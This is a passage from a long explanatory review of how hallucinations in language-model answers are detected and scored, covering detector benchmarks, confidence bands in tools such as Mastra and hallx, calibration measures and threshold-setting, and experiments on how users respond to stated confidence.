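That shows only that the figures are compatible. The same table gives a correlation of 0.64 for RAGAS, a rival tool that uses an LLM judge, which is too high to fit the assumptions above. Either RAGAS gives many summaries the same score or the experts marked on a graded scale. The table leaves out RAGAS's AUROC, so RAGAS does better on the only accuracy figure that the two tools share. Wizwand's *Fact-checking on SummEval*, a benchmark results page, lists MiniCheck at 74.8% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good summaries and its accuracy on bad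 ones. The samples and model version may differ, and a badly chosen threshold can lower balanced accuracy even when a detector ranks summaries well, but the gap is a reason to want an independent test.

The package isn't especially fast. Guntuka reports a median of 4.8 seconds per answer with the default model and puts LLM judges at 2 to 5 seconds. Valjakka and colleagues also point out that an entailment model can't tell a true but unsupported claim from a false one.

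### How well model-based checkers do

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested detectors on all three parts of HaluEval and set each threshold on separate data. They work as independent researchers. These are the AUROC values, with speeds on a laptop:

| Detector | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 | 900 |
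| Embedding similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 | 58 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 | 62 |
| Entailment model | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 | 3.9 |
| Embedding and entailment combined | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 | 3.7 |

Word overlap does far better here than in AWS's test, but Faujdar and Kadvani treat more overlap as a sign of hallucination, the opposite of AWS's assumption. They attribute this to HaluEval's false answers staying close to the topic. For HaluEval's questions, answer length is probably a bigger reason. With a 50-word source, a correct two-word name can score at most 2 × 2/(50 + 2) = 0.08 on ROUGE-L, while an 11-word false sentence with six matching words in order scores 2 × 6/(50 + 11) = 0.20.

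The combined detector was right 80.3%, 67.2% and 55.2% of the time on the three tasks, well below Turner and Kurzeja's rules that only count characters. HaluEval therefore can't show that adding similarity to entailment helps detect falsehoods, since similarity may just add some information about length.

The summary results are more useful to developers because they reveal a fault in the set-up. The entailment model was given only the first 800 characters of each source, and the median source had 3,458. Faujdar and Kadvani then split the sources into chunks, found the chunk that best supported each summary sentence and averaged the results. The AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.683, but the method needed about twenty times as many model calls, or roughly five seconds per summary at the speed in the table. In *HalluScan* (2026), a similar entailment model reached 0.584 and semantic entropy reached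 0.688, but semantic entropy needed five calls to a language model per question.

Larger and newer models do better. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. None of the researchers lists an affiliation with a company that sells a judge. One test used 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, the collection on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 22 detectors performed close to chance.

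| | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.65% | 82.66% |
| Hallucinated answers missed | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Faithful answers wrongly flagged | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Cost per 1,000 answers | $4.10 | $0.03 |

The two judges have the same balanced accuracy but would behave very differently in a product. If 50 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 and wrongly flag 274, while Perplexity Decider would catch 34 and wrongly flag 30. Perplexity Decider costs three cents per thousand answers, which weakens the main argument for word counts, but it still requires sending the text to an outside service.

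False alarms matter more when software acts on them automatically. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that deletes or rewrites claims its verifier rejects. The verifier's precision was 0.401, and the system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean.

Vendors' comparisons call for more caution. Sardana compared an LLM judge based on GPT-4o-mini with HHEM, two judges trained to detect hallucinations, and TLM, which combines a model's self-assessment with repeated answers and probabilities. TLM was among the best detectors on all six datasets, but Cleanlab, which sells TLM, hosts the code and published the study on its blog. The less flattering results are easier to trust. On a dataset that requires counting and arithmetic over Wikipedia passages, only TLM and the GPT-4o-mini judge appeared very useful.

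### Altered numbers

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested whether language models notice wrong numbers. They took real claims that fact-checkers had rated true, altered the numbers to make the claims false and asked eleven model configurations to judge them against the evidence. The ranges cover all eleven, without sample answers in the prompt:

| Change | Example | Altered claims rejected |
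|---|---|---|
| Random number of the same length | 100,000 to 423,823 | 79–97% |
| Different number, written in words | 12 to fifteen | 56–86% |
| Added minus sign | 4% to -4% | 25–63% |
| Hidden digits | 100,000 to ###### | 11–26% |

The models often treated the minus sign as a typo and filled in the hidden digits from the evidence. The last row is a harsh test, because a claim with a hidden number can't be verified but isn't clearly false. The row for minus signs covers only 51 claims. Numbers written as words may also have been harder because the changes were smaller. The paper's appendix gives the size of these changes as 10%, although the changes in its examples are larger.

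High rejection rates also came with false alarms. GPT-5 rejected 89% of the claims with random numbers but also 24% of the unaltered true claims. Giving the models an example of each kind of change helped them catch changes to minus signs. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on went from rejecting 59% of those claims to 88%, but its false alarms on unaltered true claims rose from 28% to 37%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

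A few lines of code can find a minus sign or a row of # characters every time. A plain number search would also catch most of the random replacements. It would do badly on numbers written as words. If the source has 5,000,000, the search would reject the correct "five million" along with the incorrect "fifty million", unless the developer added code to convert words to digits.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

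AWS recommends using the token method to filter out the most evident hallucinations and an LLM judge for the rest. It doesn't report a test of the combination, but its figures show that the token method would add little. Of 1,000 answers, the filter would remove 17 and leave 983 for the judge, and recall would rise from 0.53 to 0.56 at most. If the judge instead read only the answers the token method flags, this would save nearly all the judge's cost but miss at least 97% of the wrong answers. The number check that searches the cited page is a better first stage for this second arrangement, but it would still keep 43% of the wrong FinanceBench answers from reaching the judge.

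A two-stage check saves money safely only if the first stage can identify answers that don't need a second look. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, reports that a first stage with accuracy close to chance sends 90% to 100% of its cases to the second stage, which removes the saving. It also describes one arrangement that sent only uncertain cases to a full LLM judge, cutting costs by 70% to 80% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. But a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In one study of grading against a rubric, the LLM repeated 96% of the fast model's confident wrong answers.

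*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) presents evidence for a first stage that runs on an ordinary processor and scores an answer's tokens against a reference table of ranks. On FRANK, a set of summaries, sending only 10% of cases to an expensive detector preserved most of that detector's accuracy. The trade-off got worse quickly when the system sent more cases.

Liu and colleagues combined three decision models. The strongest model decides most cases and passes its least confident ones to the next, which can pass some on again. This improved balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three of the five kinds of error tested, and matched or beat GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. The team calls the result optimistic because it used the same data to choose how many cases to pass on and to report the results.

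None of these experiments includes the narrow rules that worked best on FinanceBench and the solar-cell data. Such rules can run alongside a model, because a failed calculation is good evidence of an error regardless of the model's output. A developer could block answers with faulty arithmetic before paying for a model to judge them, but nearly 99% of the FinanceBench answers would still need judging.

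## How scores become low, medium and high labels

Many products turn a hallucination score into a word such as "low" or "high" before anyone sees it. Choosing the words is a problem even when a language model does the checking. Mastra's *Hallucination scorer*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, has a model list the factual claims in an answer and compare each one with a source text. Contradicted and unsupported claims both count as hallucinated:

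score = hallucinated statements / all statements

Mastra describes the result in bands:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | no hallucination |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | low hallucination |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | mixed hallucination |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | high hallucination |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | complete hallucination |

The bands leave some scores without a description, such as 0.25 (one bad statement out of four) and 0.67 (two out of three). An answer with a single statement can only score 0 or 1. Mastra describes the top band as most or all claims contradicting the source, but an answer whose claims are all true but missing from the source would also score 1.0.

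The score also depends on which statements the program counts. Mastra's *HallucinationMetric*, a page for an older version, gives an example in which the source has three statements about OpenAI. The answer gets the size of an investment wrong, which contradicts one of the three, so it scores 0.33. If the program instead counted the four claims in the answer (a year, two founders and an amount), the same error would give 0.25. Because the older version counts the source's statements, adding seven unrelated facts to the source would lower the score to 0.1 even if the answer stayed the same.

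CrawlLama, an open-source project, relies more on surface checks. According to arn-c0de's *Hallucination Detection & Quality Control*, its detection module searches for suspicious phrases such as "Research shows that", measures how well the answer fits the context and can look up claims on Wikipedia. It returns a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a low, medium or high risk level. The default threshold for a hallucination is 0.7. The developer suggests 0.8 or higher for users who get too many false alarms, and lists 0.5 as a more sensitive setting.

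That advice changes how many answers CrawlLama flags, but users still don't know how many of the flagged answers are wrong. It also implies that a higher number is more suspicious. If that number is the confidence score, 0.9 is a warning in CrawlLama but means low risk in hallx, a Python package for the same purpose.

### One wrong dose in ten statements

Suppose a hospital tells a patient by letter to take a tablet once a week, and a chatbot summarizes the letter in ten statements. Nine are right, but the tenth gives the dose as one tablet a day. Mastra's formula gives this summary 0.1, which is below the "low" band. If five of the ten statements were wrong, but only about the hospital car park, the summary would get 0.5, or "mixed".

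One label for the tablet summary could stand for any of four quantities:

| Quantity | Value for the tablet summary |
|---|---|
| Share of bad statements | 10% |
| Probability that the answer contains an error | close to 100%, if the judge is right about the dose |
| Severity of the error | high, because the patient would take seven times the dose |
| How much could be checked | all ten statements |

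Mastra's score measures only the share of bad statements. Adding ten correct statements would halve it to 0.05, and a summary containing only the wrong dose would score 1.0, although the danger to the patient would be the same in each case. Some labels measure something different, such as assertive wording, which raises scroot's score.

In ordinary use, the share of statements that are bad can be much lower than the probability that an answer contains at least one. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested models that write clinical notes. They report that 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences clinicians checked were hallucinated. If errors were independent at that rate, 14% of ten-sentence notes and 52% of fifty-sentence notes would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in practice, which would lower these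 figures.

The same study found an omission rate of 3.45%. A note that leaves out an allergy can be dangerous, but the omission doesn't raise Mastra's score, which counts only what the answer contains.

Severity varies widely, so it needs to be judged separately. Respan, a software vendor, reports that 44% of the hallucinations in the clinical study were rated "major", compared with 16.7% of the omissions. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, based on 100 visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average can still include a few dangerous errors.

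Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, criticizes hallucination measures for treating all errors as equally severe and proposes a score for risky medical language. This score is itself a surface check that adds up hand-chosen weights for phrases about doses, urgent care and stopping treatment, so correct advice to go to an emergency room also raises it. A developer could more safely use the phrase list to decide which flagged statements a person should read first.

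Product descriptions often conflate probability, severity and grounding in a source. AIMon's *Hallucination*, the documentation for a commercial detector, describes the detector's output as a "calibrated severity score" from fully grounded to highly hallucinated. "Calibrated" suggests a probability, "severity" suggests harm and "grounded" suggests a comparison with a source.

### When nothing can be checked

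Mastra gives a score of 0 when there are no statements to count, so an empty answer gets the same "no hallucination" label as a perfect one. Suppose a chatbot fails and returns nothing for 100 of 1,000 questions, and its other answers average 0.20. The failures lower the overall average to 0.18, which makes the chatbot look better.

When the source is missing, Kerb gives the best possible score. Mastra does the opposite, because it counts claims absent from the source as hallucinated. A developer who replaced one with the other could see scores jump from one extreme to the other whenever the document search failed.

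hallx lowers the confidence when it has to skip a check. It combines three checks with almost equal weights: whether the output has the required format, whether repeated answers agree, and whether the claims match the source by fuzzy string matching. Confidence below 0.40 means high risk, 0.40 to just under 0.75 means medium, and anything higher means low. hallx's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each skipped check subtracts a penalty, so that a partial analysis doesn't look too trustworthy.

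The penalty depends on the profile the developer chooses. The table applies if the remaining checks get full marks and the package rescales their weights to add up to 1.

| Profile | Penalty per skipped check | One check skipped | Two checks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.85, low risk | 0.70, medium risk |
| Balanced | 0.25 | 0.75, low risk | 0.50, medium risk |
| Strict | 0.40 | 0.60, medium risk | 0.20, high risk |

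Under the balanced profile, an answer that was never compared with a source could therefore be labelled low risk. Penalising an unchecked answer is better than not penalising it, but the penalty makes it look the same as an answer that was checked and did moderately well.

A separate label avoids this. HaloGuard, another Python package, returns "UNKNOWN" when scoring fails. It then lets the answer through by default, but developers can choose to block it. For the same reason, researchers sometimes report coverage, the share of cases that a system judges. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) records an error rate of 0 when its system accepts no claims, but it also records a coverage of 0, so readers can see that the result is not a success.

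### Calibration and its average error

A confidence score is calibrated if, at every level, it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that the usual hallucination scores are heuristics and aren't guaranteed to be calibrated.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for language-model judges, and it works for any score that is meant as a probability. Sort n answers into bands, where band b has n_b answers, an average confidence of conf_b and a share acc_b of right answers. Then:

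ECE = sum over all bands of (n_b/n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here is an invented set of 200 answers that people have marked:

| Band | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0.30 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| Medium | 60 | 0.60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| High | 100 | 0.90 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Total | 200 | 0.69 | 137 | 0.685 | | 0.095 |

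The ECE is 0.095. The high band has 20 wrong answers, but its scores imply 10. The low band has more right answers than its scores imply. If all 200 answers were in one band, these two errors would nearly cancel and the ECE would be 0.005, so a published ECE is hard to interpret unless the bands are also reported.

The calibration error of the labels "low", "medium" and "high" can be measured only if each label has a number attached. The simplest way to provide one is to publish the share of checked answers with that label that were right, such as 80 out of 100.

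Good calibration doesn't make a detector useful. A program that gave each of the 200 answers a confidence of 0.685 would have an ECE of 0 but couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. *HalluScan*, which tested six detectors on 600 answers from small models, also found that the best-calibrated detector was poor at telling them apart. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE, 0.083, but an AUROC of only 0.527, and the researcher first had to reverse its scores because they were higher for correct answers. Self-evaluation had the best AUROC, 0.688, with an ECE of 0.390.

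High scores can also be badly wrong. *HalluScan* ranked the answers by their consistency across repeated attempts. The top eighth had an average confidence of 0.93, but 36% of those answers were hallucinated.

Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, measured how much calibration helps. The team, mostly from Amazon, used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. These are the results for a method that takes the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct:

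| Dataset | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.182 |
| HaluEval summaries | 0.385 | 0.198 |
| BIG-bench | 0.363 | 0.207 |
| FEVER | 0.074 | 0.073 |

About 69% of the TriviaQA answers were right. Giving every answer a probability of 0.69 would score 0.214, which is better than the uncalibrated method's score. Calibration doesn't always help. On FEVER, it made the best single method's score slightly worse, from 0.058 to 0.063.

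Valentin and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for calibration, which is over 14,000 answers for TriviaQA, although they describe the number of labels needed as small. They could use this many because a program labelled the answers by searching them for the correct answer's text. A company that needs people to read its answers would have far fewer labels.

Language-model judges need calibrating too. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes them as overconfident and corrects this with a small model trained on the judge's internal states, which many commercial services don't expose.

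### Fitting a threshold to labelled answers

A developer can set the cut-off for "high" using answers that people have marked right or wrong. hallx supports this by storing reviewers' verdicts and suggesting a new cut-off. A cautious method is to try several cut-offs, measure the error rate among the answers above each one, and keep the lowest cut-off where that rate is acceptably small.

The observed error rate isn't enough for this, because a small sample can be lucky. *COIN* (2025) and Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound instead. If w of m accepted answers are wrong, the bound U is the error rate at which a sample with w or fewer errors would occur with probability δ, typically 5%. With no errors in the sample, this simplifies to:

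U = 1 − δ^(1/m)

With 59 answers and no errors, U is just under 5%. In the invented set, 20 of the 100 high-confidence answers were wrong and U is about 28%, so a developer shouldn't promise an error rate of 20%. These are the numbers of labelled answers needed in the high band to bring U down to a target:

| Wrong answers found | Target 10% | Target 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
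| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 |

The top row is optimistic because, if the true error rate is 3%, a sample of 59 has only a 17% chance of containing no errors, so a good cut-off would usually fail the test. Estimating an error rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 answers from the band. Reviewers can draw these from the high band alone, so they don't have to check answers that would be labelled low or medium.

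Trying many cut-offs further raises the number of accepted answers needed, since one cut-off may pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues' guarantee applies to cut-offs fixed in advance, but they also report a stricter version that corrects for trying many. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tests 100 candidates and considers only those with at least 30 accepted answers. Under its correction, a cut-off with no errors needs 168 accepted answers for a 5% target, compared with 59 for a single cut-off. The paper also describes a simpler rule, accepting any cut-off with a low enough observed error rate, but notes that this carries no guarantee.

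The bound is only as reliable as the labels behind it. Badshah and colleagues label answers in three ways: exact match with the gold answer, word overlap of at least 0.5, or the verdict of another language model. With overlap labels, the bound covers agreement with those labels, even where they contain mistakes like those ROUGE makes on long answers.

Labelled answers can also set the weights in a composite score. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tune their weights on answers the user has graded. They found that the best individual score varied widely between datasets. But each part added to a composite also has to be fitted. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) makes this point about panels of judges, where the same limited set of labels has to be used for both fitting and checking.

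Another option is to correct the scores before setting the cut-offs. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three language-model judges were stricter than doctors. The researchers used 300 expert scores of model diagnoses and 30 expert evaluations of ward diagnoses to fit isotonic regressions, which map each judge's scores to expert scores without changing their order. The average difference then fell to zero, as the method guarantees on the data used to fit it. Testing whether the correction works would require a separate set of answers.

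Labels also help with monitoring. CrawlLama reports a "detection rate", the share of checked answers that it flags, which a developer could mistake for the share that are hallucinated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects this kind of figure with error rates measured on labelled answers. In terms of recall and the false-alarm rate, the usual correction is:

share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(recall − false-alarm rate)

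If a check catches 80% of wrong answers, also flags 20% of correct ones, and flags 260 of 1,000 answers in total, the share of wrong answers is (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10. That is 10%, although the check flagged 26%.

### New topics and new models

All these methods rely on future answers resembling the labelled ones. In the invented set, 58% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones fall in the high band. If those two rates stay the same, the error rate in the high band rises from 20% to 35% on a harder topic where half the chatbot's answers are wrong, and falls to 6% on an easier topic where 10% are wrong.

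*HalluScan* tested thresholds in this way on three question sets. The small models hallucinated on 93% of TruthfulQA questions, 74% of open-domain questions and 2.5% of commonsense questions. Thresholds fitted to either of the first two sets had an average F1 of 0.06 on the commonsense questions. When transferred between the first two sets, they had F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.85, lower than the 0.85 and 0.96, respectively, from flagging every answer. The commonsense result is uncertain because it depends on only five hallucinated answers.

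The rates can also change. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested two detectors that mostly worked well on single topics. On pooled topics, their AUROC for one level of hallucination dropped to 0.57 and 0.60 because typical scores differed from topic to topic. VRTY's typical ranges differ in the same way between short factual answers and customer-support replies, so one cut-off can't suit both.

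Valentin and colleagues' calibration partly addresses this. Their program groups similar questions and answers, finds the group with the largest calibration error and corrects that group's scores. It repeats this until every group's error is below a limit. A topic missing from the labelled data has no group of its own, so the correction may not fit it.

Switching to a new model can have the same effect even when the topic stays the same. Suppose the old model copied phrases from the source and the new one paraphrases them. Correct answers would get lower word-overlap scores, and many would move from "high" to "medium" even if the new model made fewer mistakes. The developer would need to label a fresh sample of the new model's answers before keeping the old cut-offs.

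## Experiments on what users do with stated confidence

A confidence label matters only if it changes what people do with an answer. People can over-rely on answers by accepting wrong ones, or under-rely on them by rejecting right ones. A stern warning on every answer would probably reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. To reduce both, a label has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

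In a typical experiment, people answer a question themselves, see an AI's answer with a stated confidence level, and then decide whether to change their own answer. The experiments below showed participants either a model's own confidence or values the researchers chose. None used a score from word and number checks.

### Confidence that matches the accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. A model made predictions about the same individuals. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and these figures closely matched its real accuracy.

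Participants who didn't see the model's confidence figures chose its prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the figures chose it much more often when confidence was above 80%. A good display should have this effect, but the final predictions were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the same cases were difficult for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already. When its confidence was low, people's own predictions were even less accurate than the model's, so rejecting its advice didn't help.

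### A score that is ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. Their 252 participants decided whether each photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each person had ten practice photos and then 30 that counted.

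In the first of two experiments, participants got no help in judging the scores. Only 12 of 42 people recognized the underconfident AI as such, and 11 of 42 recognized the overconfident one. Most thought the scores were about right. They had little chance of finding out, because nobody told them which practice answers were correct, and ten photos are too few to distinguish 70% accuracy from 80% anyway.

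In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told people beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on the practice photos. This time 32 of 42 people recognized the underconfidence and 31 of 42 recognized the overconfidence.

The published rates imply roughly these counts, out of 1,260 final answers per group:

| Stated confidence | Help | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
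|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 147 | 65 | 82 |
| 70% | no | 238 | 88 | 150 |
| 80% | no | 236 | 145 | 91 |
| 60% | yes | 174 | 86 | 88 |
| 70% | yes | 241 | 83 | 158 |
| 80% | yes | 173 | 72 | 101 |

Without help, people who saw inflated scores gave up 145 right answers to follow the AI, compared with 88 for those who saw calibrated scores. People who saw scores that were too low missed much of the AI's good advice.

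The help halved the losses caused by the overconfident AI, from 145 to 72. But it also reduced the number of corrected answers from 236 to 173, so the net gain hardly changed. According to the survey, people who learned that the scores were wrong also lost trust in the AI's predictions, although these were as accurate as before. They followed the AI less often without getting much better at choosing when to follow it.

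Calibrated scores produced the best results in both experiments. In the first, they improved accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the miscalibrated scores. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, so calibrated scores raised their accuracy to about 77%, above the AI's own 70%. No group used the AI without a confidence score, so the experiments don't show whether calibrated scores are better than no scores.

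### Learning from feedback

People can correct for a misleading score if they keep finding out whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, the AI's judgment of which colour had more dots, and its confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and learned the result after each of the 50 rounds. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

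| Confidence scores | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the reversed condition, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions.

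Some surface checks produce reversed scores for certain questions, as in the $40 and London examples. A chatbot user would probably find this pattern harder to learn than these participants did, because users rarely get immediate feedback. The scores in the experiment also separated right from wrong almost perfectly, whereas the number check that searched the cited page had an AUROC of only 0.63 on FinanceBench.

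Feedback doesn't remove over-reliance either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested conversational AI advice. People who got feedback adjusted to the model's reliability, but a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded them 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. Two other experiments ended with trials without feedback, in which models changed people's minds 89% of the time when they had been unsure and 44% when they had been confident.

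### Low, medium and high wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the closest tests of a three-level label. In it, 301 people estimated how likely a language model's answer was to be right, based on its explanation. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was about 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models therefore had useful information that their explanations didn't convey.

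Another 179 participants saw answers worded to express low, medium or high confidence, such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Each step up made people more confident in the answer. Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. To simulate wording that reflects the model's confidence, they then kept only the judgments where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

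Their own answers didn't improve, though. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like the participants in the income experiment, they often had no better answer of their own.

In the experiment, longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them judge the answer. People's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence. Ritika's program, by contrast, treats length as a warning sign.

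In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues tested displays much like those in commercial products. Most of the team worked at Meta at the time. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Below it, some people saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, as plain text or in a bubble, and others saw a percentage, 85% or 30%. Other groups saw source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and a control group saw only the answer.

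The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right. These are the average ratings of accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, from people who saw some statement of confidence:

| Comparison | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence and low confidence | 3.77 | 3.62 |
| Right answer and wrong answer | 3.77 | 3.62 |

Stated confidence affected the ratings as much as correctness did. The study found no sign that this effect differed between right and wrong answers. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg, so even a small increase in users' belief in it could matter.

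However, a difference of 0.15 points is small, and the participants were rating a screenshot of a question they hadn't asked. Ratings often did not differ from those in the control group. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer significantly affected their trust. Trust rose by 0.5 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 when it was wrong. It fell further when people had seen high confidence, perhaps partly because they had started with more trust.

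In interviews, eight people aged 16 to 29 understood such labels in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the interview. A score that measures only shared words doesn't fit any of these meanings well.

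### Whether people check for themselves

If users read a label as proof that someone has checked the answer, they may stop checking it themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded what 192 participants did while answering eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four of them. Participants could open links in the model's answer or search the web.

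One group saw no uncertainty display. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with separate scores for the main claim and each supporting or opposing argument. The fourth saw individual words highlighted in red, with darker shades where the model had given the word a lower probability. The table gives the researchers' estimates:

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Opened a link | Searched the web | Final accuracy |
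|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 55% | 23% | no clear change | no clear change | 62% |
| Each argument | 52% | 18% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Single words | 57% | 11% | no clear change | no clear change | 65% |

The diagram reduced checking the most. People opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, although they didn't agree with the model more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources. One participant in that group saw no need to verify because the tool had summarized "all key information".

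The single score is most like a product's confidence label. It had no clear effect on how often people checked, but it may have helped them choose what to check. People who saw it reported using a web search for 51% of the questions that the model got wrong and 40% of those it got right. But the differences in accuracy between the four groups' answers were too small to be reliable.

The researchers used the model's scores without calibrating them, so calibrated scores might have worked better. The participants were also unusually careful. Nearly all had a university degree, and many said they already knew AI makes mistakes. The search box on the page may also have encouraged them to check the answers.

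Checking habits also vary widely outside the laboratory. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 39 people said they never verify answers and 14 said they always do. Looking up more information online was among the most common methods, and asking the chatbot how confident it was among the least common. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also found that some participants checked everything and others never saw a need to question the chatbot. A confidence label can hardly make people who already check everything check more, and those who never question the chatbot may ignore it.

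### Marking phrases and other alternatives

Word highlighting can show which part of an answer is doubtful, unlike a graded label, but the medical experiment suggests that we shouldn't assume it helps. Highlighting raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, but agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, and people didn't check more. Some participants found the colours useful for deciding what to verify, while others called them "visual noise".

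Those colours showed how predictable each word was to the model, not whether a source supported it. A model can also be sure of a false claim, which leaves the most dangerous phrase unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring individual phrases, warns that users may assume someone has checked everything that isn't highlighted. Users could make the same assumption about a number check that marks unmatched figures but leaves "margins remained stable" unmarked.

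*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared highlighting uncertain words with two other methods. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o. One group saw ordinary advice, and the others saw advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with hints instead of a direct answer.

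The methods reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people follow the advice less often, even when it was good. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the advice. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better when to follow advice, and only on the logic questions. Hints helped people rely on themselves when they should, but took significantly longer to read. Bo and colleagues also found that people could become more confident after wrongly following or rejecting advice.

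Another option is to show the evidence for each claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that does this for questions about academic papers. The 26 participants trusted the language model less than they did with a standard interface, but the study found no significant difference in how much they relied on it. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

These experiments give no clear winner, and none tested the plainest message a surface check can produce, such as "480 does not occur in the source". That message would probably work better than "medium confidence", because users could quickly check it and it doesn't suggest that the rest of the answer is right. But highlighting uncertain words sounded sensible too, so a developer should test the message on users before relying on it.

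### What carries over to word and number checks

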